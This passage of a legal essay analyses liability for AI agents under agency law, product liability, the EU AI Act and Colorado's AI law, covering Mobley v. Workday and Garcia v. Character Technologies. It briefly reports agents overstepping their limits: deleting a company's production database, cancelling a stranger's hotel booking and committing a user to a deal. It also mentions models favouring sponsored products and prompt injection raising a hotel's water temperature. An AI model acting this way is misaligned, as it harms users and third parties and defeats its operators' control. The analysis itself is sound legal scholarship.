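|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool | The human directs each step | A search engine query | Product defects and warnings |
| Collaboration led by the human | The human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors |
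| Collaboration led by the AI | The AI supplies advice and the human acts on it | Lawyers filing cases that ChatGPT had invented, in *Mata v. Avianca* | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the goal or pursues a new one | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Frolic, followed by strict product liability for the developer |

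In the *Mata* example, Yao would divide the blame according to what the lawyers could see. If the system had presented invented cases as real with no hint of doubt, its developer might share liability. If it had labelled them unverified and told the lawyers to check, the lawyers would be mainly responsible.

Since one run can contain several types, Yao would have courts classify the step that caused harm. The agent's log should show whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the harmful step stayed within the agent's permissions. It should also show whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation, though this alone does not decide the type. In the hotel example, the traveller asked for a room and the agent cancelled someone else's booking to free one. The cancellation was a step towards the traveller's goal,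 so this was collaboration despite the harm. If the agent had started booking rooms to resell for profit without being asked, it would have drifted.

The comparison with independent contractors is awkward, however. Someone who hires a contractor often avoids liability because the victim can sue the contractor, but here the contractor would be software, which the victim can't sue. Yao would instead hold responsible whoever built or deployed the agent without proper limits. In the travel company's case, that would be the company itself, since it chose its agent's permissions. The contractor test then adds little, because responsibility depends on who set the permissions.

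Treating drift as a frolic raises a different difficulty, because it releases the user and moves liability to the developer. An operator would want the same release and could argue that its agent had abandoned the assigned job. That sounds much like the autonomy defence, so in California AB 316 might bar a company that used the agent from making the argument, even if the company called it frolic.

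### Divided loyalty

A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not take secret commissions. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of these duties, and they want developers to cover loyalty and conflicts of interest when training models to behave well.

It is hard to keep an AI agent loyal to one party when several parties influence its behaviour. The traveller wants the cheapest suitable flight. The travel company writes the agent's standing instructions and may earn $30 more if the agent picks a partner airline. The laboratory shaped the model's behaviour before either of them used it, which is why Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals". The tests in which most models favoured sponsored products suggest that such conflicts are already common.

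Agency law allows a human broker to serve two sides if both know and agree. The travel company could likewise tell travellers about its commission. But it may not know what preferences the model acquired in training, and travellers can't properly consent to an influence they don't know about.

Complete loyalty to users would also be bad for everyone else. An agent that cared only about its user would have good reason to cancel the stranger's room. Kolt therefore proposes a principle he calls inclusivity, under which agents would serve wider social interests as well as their users'. This would protect outsiders, but it would make AI agents even less like human agents, who owe loyalty to a principal.

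A simpler approach is to place the duty of loyalty on the travel company. The company is a legal person, and if it agrees to book travel on a customer's behalf, it can itself be the customer's agent. It would then owe the duty and would keep or breach it through the software.

### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, and says his article does not directly examine how the doctrine applies to AI agents in court. He combines it with economic research on why people don't always do what those they work for want. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, misread the scope of its authority, serve someone else's interests, or hand work to another agent. The usual remedies for human agents may fail with software. A bonus may not change how it behaves, people may be unable to monitor it at the speed it works, and there is no clear way to fine it.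 Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility into how companies build and run them and rules that divide liability among everyone involved.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about existing technology. They treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent with software. Much of their case depends on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A payment API could refuse every charge above $500, so an AI agent could not exceed the limit as a human clerk might. Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger than the discipline that the law imposes on human agents.

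This is a good answer where someone has built the right limit, but nobody had at PocketOS. The Davos case was harder still, because the agent could commit Heyneman to a deal through ordinary messages. A payment limit does not stop an agent from promising to pay, and a messaging service can't easily distinguish a polite reply from the acceptance of a $31,000 deal.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit about agency and AI treats the company that supplies the software as an agent, which avoids the question of whether software itself can be one. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software. He says every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

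Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer's job of deciding whom to reject. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that distinguishes delegation to "an automated agent versus a live human one". She reasoned that if the law made that distinction, an employer could escape it by handing its hiring to software.

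She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it do not know. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

However, Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. That left disparate impact, which concerns practices that harm one group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. For example, a tool might advance 60% of white applicants but only 30% of equally qualified Black applicants.

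In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for such a decision a "low bar", and Mobley had met it. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 strengthened the agency theory. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday argued that it could be liable under California's discrimination law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own regulated conduct. She also let the plaintiffs use California law for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its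 California headquarters. The plaintiffs had no permission to add an Asian American plaintiff's race claim or a new theory that Workday was a direct employer, so she struck out both.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The company says that its technology considers only job qualifications, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to refuse to certify wider classes and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

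- Each employer switches on and configures the features, and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge agency job by job.
- For most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that the challenged features ever scored them.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

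The comparison between employers is less damaging than it sounds. Most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so employers with very different rejection rates could produce identical outcomes. The argument about configuration is more serious because it concerns control. If Lin accepts it, Workday might still be an agent in law, but each applicant would have to prove that separately, which few could afford. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

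*Mobley* also has a limited reach because it depends on statutes that mention agents, and the general law of negligence has no such wording. The stranger who lost a hotel room could not use *Mobley* to sue the laboratory that developed the model. Employers cannot avoid the discrimination laws by giving the work to a vendor, and Workday's liability as an agent would be in addition to theirs.

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, favours leaving courts to develop the law of AI agents case by case. This approach is attractive because courts can act without waiting for Congress, as Lin did in *Mobley* by applying decades-old statutes to a new technology. But it is also slow. *Mobley* will be about four years old by the March hearing, and the court will still be deciding who may sue together.

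## When is an agent a defective product?

Under agency law, liability depends on whom an AI agent was acting for, while product liability depends on the condition of the agent itself. Product liability mainly concerns developers, but an operator that builds an agent, alters it heavily or sells it under its own name can be liable in the same way. This applies especially in the European Union, where new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

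### Three kinds of defect in American law

The Restatement divides defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. In *Liability for AI Agents*, the Belgian law professor Herbosch (2025) applies each kind to AI and points out that a wrong output does not prove a defect, because every AI system makes some mistakes.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", even if the maker took all possible care. A delivery robot that leaves the factory with a faulty sensor has a manufacturing defect. Liability for such defects is truly strict, since the victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

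A design defect affects every copy of a product. The victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. If an agent running a hotel's hot water raises the temperature and scalds a guest, the guest might propose a fixed limit that the agent cannot override. Courts weigh the cost of such a change against the harm it would prevent, so although this liability is called strict, the test is much like the one for negligence.

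The alternative can be different training data, a better screen for human supervisors or no AI at all. An ordinary thermostat would be a stronger alternative if the agent saved the hotel only a few dollars a month than if it halved the heating bill. Victims have more trouble when they challenge the software's decisions. No developer can test every scenario, so after a self-driving car crash, for example, the victim may have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested that particular one.

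Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and others combine the two tests. Consumers have few settled expectations of AI agents, and a developer can lower them by publicising an agent's limits.

A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings. The maker must warn the people who use or supervise the product, but not necessarily the person it injures. The hotel may read a warning that the agent sometimes chooses dangerous temperatures, but the guest won't see it. A clear warning therefore helps the developer's defense and strengthens the case against an operator that ignored it.

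### Is software a product?

The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially. It also covers other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Software fits this definition awkwardly. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers and charges a monthly fee can argue that it provides a service, not a product. Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products, as when a mother sued over a video game that she said inspired a player to stab her son.

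Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products because the usual reasons for product liability apply to them. The developer created the risk and profits from it, and a victim would struggle to trace a fault back through the supply chain. The best-known American ruling on AI partly supports this view.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

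The companies argued that the app was a service. In her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway found that courts had split over similar software. A California court had considered Facebook more like a service, while a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone. Conway held that the companies' app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content.

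Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component. A laboratory that licenses a model to an operator could face a similar claim, although Garcia alleged an unusually close connection between Google and the app. According to her complaint, the founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google, which later supplied the computing services the app needed.

At that stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and related lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement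 or reopen the case.

The ruling therefore shows little more than that such a claim can survive an early challenge. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give other plaintiffs false hope, but he also raises the possibility that such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

Conway's distinction may be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. A chatbot harms people mostly through words, so its developer can argue that the complaint is about expression. But an agent that scalds a guest does so by changing a temperature, and leaving out a temperature limit is a design choice.

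### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles in the EU the question that divided the American courts. It applies to products that companies first supply or use commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

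The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat software as a product even if customers use it through the cloud and pay by subscription. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. An operator that builds an agent on a university's free model may therefore be the only manufacturer a victim can sue.

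The directive uses a single test instead of the three American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity, its effects in combination with other products and any ability to keep learning.

These rules are tougher on developers than American law in two respects. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing its dangers. And under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The recital resembles California's ban on the autonomy defence, but it only guides judges in interpreting the rules.

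Interference by an outsider does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make the hotel's agent raise the water temperature. If weak security made the agent defective, the guest can recover full damages from the manufacturer, which then has to pursue the attacker for reimbursement.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that, while it controlled the product, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That defence might cover a new kind of failure, but it would not cover prompt injection, which is already well known.

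A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were behind schedule in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes their progress as of late summer 2026.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
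| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. The delays matter because a victim generally cannot rely on a directive alone when suing a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must apply the old law and interpret it as consistently with the directive as they can.

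Some national rules will also differ. Finland, for example, will continue to deny manufacturers the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### Updates after the sale

Product law has traditionally focused on the moment a product left the factory, but developers keep changing agents after customers start using them. Under the European Union directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the product went on the market, if the defect came from its own software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

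If a developer's overnight update makes the hotel's agent choose dangerous temperatures, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent was safe when the hotel first subscribed. That defense also fails if the developer left a known security hole open.

An update can also bring an older agent under the new rules. When an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as entering the market again on the date of the modification. The new rules would therefore probably cover an agent that a company launched in 2025 and rebuilt in 2027.

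### Help with proof

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, in a form that people can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

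The directive also requires courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- **Defect**, if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Lacking a logging function that the law requires counts as breaking such a rule.
- **Causation**, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
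- **Either or both**, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the disputed point is likely.

The last presumption is the most relevant to AI. According to the recitals of the European Union directive, victims do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult. They must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, so how much the presumption helps depends on the country's usual standard of proof. Herbosch notes that some legal systems normally require a probability approaching 90%. The presumption greatly helps a victim there who can show 60%, but it may help little in Ireland, where the usual civil standard is already "more likely than not".

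Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That would help victims, but it may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids countries to offer more or less protection than it provides.

### When an operator becomes a manufacturer

In the United States, a hotel that only uses an agent does not sell or distribute it, so the guest would have to prove that the hotel was negligent. But under the Restatement, a company that sells another firm's product as its own has the same liability as the manufacturer.

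The European definition of a manufacturer is broader. A company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer even if it never sells a copy. The travel company that wrote its own wrapper around a licensed model would probably qualify, and the laboratory could also be liable if the model were a defective component. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it puts its name or trademark on someone else's agent and so presents itself as the maker.

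An operator can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into use. Where product safety rules do not define what is substantial, a change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

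There seem to be no rulings yet on how this applies to agents. The table gives the likely results if the travel company started with another firm's finished agent. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples.

| Change by the travel company | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs the agent to list partner airlines first | Probably not | It creates no new danger |
| Instructs the agent to advise travellers on medicines | Probably, if unforeseen | The new purpose could injure people |
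| Fine-tunes the agent on past bookings, to match the company's tone | Probably not | Its purpose and risks stay much the same |
| Fine-tunes the agent to act without asking questions | Possibly | It may take more dangerous actions |
| Adds a tool that reads weather forecasts | Probably not | It adds little risk |
| Adds a tool that controls hotel boilers | Probably, if unforeseen | It creates a physical danger |

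The size of a change to an agent is a poor guide to whether the customer who made it becomes a manufacturer. A customer can turn a booking agent into a medical adviser with one sentence of instructions, while weeks of fine-tuning may only make it more polite. Much also depends on what the developer foresaw, so customers are more likely to become manufacturers if the developer describes the agent's intended uses narrowly.

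The requirement that the change happen outside the manufacturer's control could cause problems. A developer that authorises a change keeps control of it, so fine-tuning through the developer's own service may leave the developer responsible. An operator could argue more broadly that every change to a hosted agent is within the developer's control, because the developer can always update the agent. If courts accepted this, customers could hardly ever become manufacturers by modifying hosted agents. Courts would do better to ask whether the developer approved the particular change. A developer does not consent to the connection of a new tool merely by making it technically possible.

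An operator that becomes a manufacturer by changing an agent can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the change did not affect. Otherwise, the victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies must then divide it among themselves.

### Why lost money usually falls outside

Product liability doesn't help the stranger whose hotel room the travel company's agent cancelled, because the loss is purely financial. Herbosch notes that American product liability consistently excludes such losses, while negligence law excludes them only sometimes. The European directive also excludes them, along with privacy violations and discrimination that cause no covered damage.

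Courts usually give two reasons for such limits. Buyers can protect themselves by contract, and financial losses can spread almost without end, as when a late delivery stops a factory and its workers lose overtime pay. The first reason does not apply to the stranger, who had no contract with the travel company. The second is also weak here, since the loss was the price of one room.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damaged property and destroyed data, with some exceptions. Suppose the travel company's agent deletes files from a traveller's cloud storage to make room for tickets. If it deletes family photographs and recovering them costs €400, the traveller can claim the €400. The traveller can claim nothing under the directive for pictures taken for a client, because it excludes data used for work. The directive does cover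 a laptop used for both work and private life, although it excludes data with the same mixed use.

The directive compensates only damage suffered by human beings, so PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its deleted database. The company would have had to rely on its contracts or on national law.

Supporters of stricter rules often compare AI with dangerous consumer goods. Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits the case of the scalded guest, but an agent that books, buys and signs will mostly cause losses other than physical harm.

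Companies can often make their customers bear those losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French news site, gives the example of JPMorgan, which does this with losses from its AI agent. The directive forbids contract terms that reduce a manufacturer's liability to victims, but only for liability under the directive itself. The ban therefore does not affect a clause about lost money, though other consumer law might.

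### Herbosch's case for modest reform

Herbosch thinks today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products that existing law can cover them with some targeted changes. The argument starts from developers' incentives. For example, a developer that expects to pay only $400,000 in claims has a financial reason to skip a $1 million safety improvement, even if it would prevent $3 million of harm.

The developer can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it chooses the training data and safeguards, and it can spread the cost of any harm through its prices. Herbosch would therefore ideally make developers strictly liable, with two exceptions. An operator should be liable for a free and informed decision to use a risky agent, such as a doctor's decision to rely on a tool whose error rate they know. When an agent brings large benefits to people other than its developer and users, society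 should share the cost of the harm, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

American courts would treat most AI mistakes as design defects, so they would ask whether the developer acted reasonably rather than hold it strictly liable. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable.

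The suggestion depends on what counts as the product. If the product is only the finished system that turns inputs into outputs, bad training data resembles a bad raw material, such as defective steel. If the product includes the training process, choosing the data is part of the design. Herbosch accepts that no established case law treats training data as a manufacturing defect.

Treating an agent's mistakes as manufacturing defects would work well in some cases. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent on accurate fare rules, but a supplier's file labels 2% of non-refundable fares as refundable. The agent then departs from what the developer intended, as a car with a cracked axle does. The approach works badly if the developer trained the agent exactly as planned and it still mishandles passwords. Courts could call that training inadequate, but then almost any mistake would be proof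 of inadequate training. Herbosch might welcome that result, but it would be a much larger reform than the word "targeted" suggests.

Another proposal, from Herbosch, deals with uncertain causation by borrowing a rule from some medical cases, where courts multiply the harm by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Suppose an agent ruins $90,000 of equipment, and there is a 40% chance that careless training was the cause. Under the ordinary rule the owner gets nothing, because the owner must show that careless training was more likely than not the cause. Under Herbosch's approach the owner would get 40% of the loss, or $36,000. This seems fairer when nobody can know what a better-trained agent would have done, although an expert would still have to estimate the percentage.

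### Does an agent have a design?

A more basic objection is that an agent's conduct does not follow from a fixed design. It depends on the model, the operator's instructions, the available tools and the text the agent reads, and the model's output is often partly random. The same request can produce different actions on different days, so a victim who proposes a better model cannot easily show that it would have acted differently at the crucial moment.

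The objection is strong against claims about an agent's judgement but weak against claims that it lacked fixed limits. A maximum water temperature would have protected the guest whatever the model decided. At PocketOS, a confirmation step for deleting production data would probably have stopped the deletion, even though nobody could have predicted how the agent would reach that point. American victims will usually do better to criticise a missing limit than the model. This may change whom they sue, because the company that should have added the limit may be the operator or a cloud platform.

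Herbosch's main examples, medical scanners and self-driving cars, perform narrower tasks than an agent with a company's passwords. He limits his argument to present-day systems and accepts that the law may later need to give more weight to the agent's own behaviour.

The European test already makes that easier, because the guest does not have to propose another design. But a judge must still decide how much safety people may expect from an agent that does not always act the same way. The judge could sensibly compare how often the agent chooses a dangerous temperature with how often a human engineer does, which would require records from many hotels.

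## What precautions must an operator take?

Product liability rarely applies to a company that only uses an agent, so a victim's claim against the company usually depends on whether it was careful enough. Regulators have begun to list some precautions in advance, mostly for agents that make decisions about people. For other agents, a court decides after the accident what a careful company would have done.

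### Which agents are high-risk

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and operators of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an agent can fall into that category. First, it may be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or be a regulated product itself, if the law requires an outside body to check that product. Second, its intended purpose may be among the uses that Annex III of the Act lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

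The travel company's booking agent does none of these things. But if the company used an agent to rank people applying to be tour guides, that agent would be high-risk. Hogan Lovells points out that having a manager approve each ranking would not automatically change this. Dividing the work among several linked agents would not avoid the high-risk category either. Freshfields explains that a part of the system can stay outside the category only if it is genuinely separable and its job is procedural or preparatory, such as converting CVs into a standard format.

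The draft guidelines are much stricter about general-purpose agents. If a developer presents its agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promoted them. Hogan Lovells calls this a "very significant expansion" that could affect operators too. Read literally, the guidelines might impose the full set of duties on a travel company that uses such an agent only to book flights, which seems excessive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but Addleshaw Goddard sees them as a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach.

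### Article 26, duty by duty

Suppose the travel company buys an agent made to rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the official text of the operator's duties, and the table applies those duties to this example.

| Duty | What the travel company has to do |
|---|---|
| Use as instructed | Follow the developer's instructions, for example on which jobs the agent suits |
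| Human oversight | Assign people who have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the agent |
| Input data | Make sure that any data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Monitoring | Watch how the agent performs; if proper use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, tell the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use |
| Incident reports | Report a serious incident immediately, to the developer first and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities |
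| Logs | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| Notice to workers | Tell staff and their representatives in advance if the agent will assess employees |
| Notice to affected people | Tell applicants that the agent makes or assists with the decision |
| Cooperation | Work with the authorities when they take action over the agent |

Public bodies must also check that the system is in an EU database, and police forces need authorisation for certain biometric searches. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

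Article 26 does not say how much of an agent's work a human must check. If the agent ranks 2,000 applications a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time employees. The company would probably check a sample and investigate unusual patterns. Whether that is enough depends partly on the developer's instructions, because the operator must carry out the oversight measures the developer specifies, and vague instructions weaken that duty.

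Six months of logs may also be too little. A rejected applicant might learn from a news report a year later that the agent had favoured men. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires a period appropriate to the agent's purpose, so a careful company would consider how long applicants have to sue. But data protection law may limit how long it can keep their details.

The definition of "serious incident" in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent that systematically rejected women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

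Some operators must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk agent. Under the amended provisions, as copied in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who the agent might harm and what the operator would do if it did.

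A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Taking on the developer's duties

If the travel company told a general office assistant that was not already high-risk to rank the applicants, this new purpose would make the assistant high-risk and the company its provider under Article 25. The company would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the assistant meets the Act's requirements.

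The original developer normally has to help by sharing documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. In that case, the travel company would have to prove that a product it did not build was safe, perhaps without access to the developer's test results, so buying the specialised agent would almost certainly be cheaper.

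### When the European duties begin

None of the Article 26 duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For agents in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Companies can comply with the Act without the standards, but a system that follows them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements.

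The high-risk rules don't apply to an agent that a private company starts using before the relevant date, unless the agent's design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and try to keep its design unchanged. That would be difficult because developers often replace their models, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

A much weaker duty already applies to every operator, including one whose agent only books flights. Since February 2025, the Act has required companies to address "AI literacy", their staff's ability to use AI sensibly. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of it, but after the 2026 amendments they only have to take measures to support its development. The Act's bans on certain practices also apply whatever an agent's risk category.

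### Colorado's disclosure law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI statute, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state replaced the statute before it took effect and dropped both the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the new act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

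Colorado's rewritten AI law covers technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) summarises its main requirements as disclosures to consumers, explanations after adverse outcomes, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. An operator has 30 days to explain an adverse outcome, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

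Rejected applicants cannot sue under the act, as Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the travel company failed to explain 50 rejections and each counted as a separate violation, it could owe up to $1 million.

The act also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The travel company could not, for example, make its software supplier pay for discrimination that the travel company itself committed.

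Colorado law used to require companies to be careful, but now it mostly requires them to tell people what they are doing. A disclosure rule is easier to comply with and enforce, but a company could disclose everything and still run a bad agent. The explanations companies must give may help victims more than the penalties, because victims could use them as evidence in a discrimination claim.

### Advice from American agencies and Singapore

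The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies have issued guidance specifically on AI agents. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the agencies warn about agents' expanded access to systems, their interactions with each other, and the difficulty of tracing who is responsible for a decision. The agencies recommend human oversight, monitoring, logs and "least-privilege access", which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

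A booking agent needs to be able to cancel reservations it made, but not anyone else's. If the hotel's system let the travel company set that limit, the company could have applied least privilege and prevented its agent from cancelling the stranger's hotel room, whatever the agent decided to do.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to restrict an agent's tools and permissions in advance, make specific people accountable for it, and test and monitor it. It also advises giving users the information they need to use the agent responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, and warns that people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while.

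| Source | Does it bind operators? | Which agents it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 of the AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk agents |
| AI literacy duty in the AI Act | Yes, now | All agents that companies use |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes, from January 2027 unless a court delays it | Agents that influence consequential decisions |
| CISA and partner agencies | No | All agents |
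| Singapore's framework | No | All agents |

Both kinds of rule can matter in a private lawsuit. Many American courts treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. German law has a similar rule that can cover purely financial loss, though a court would first have to decide that Article 26 was meant to protect individual victims. Official advice has less force, but a victim can present it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

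### Weighing the cost of a precaution

The booking agent, like most business software, falls outside the high-risk rules and Colorado's act. How careful its operator must be therefore depends mainly on negligence law.

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

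Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. An approval step that costs $20,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $10,000. Because the step costs less than the $50,000 it saves in expected losses, a company that left it out would be careless.

The result depends on whether the approver pays attention. An employee who sees 200 requests a day may start clicking "yes" without reading them. The table compares an attentive approver, an inattentive one and a technical block that stops the agent from taking certain actions. All the figures are invented.

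| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $60,000 | – |
| Attentive approver | $20,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
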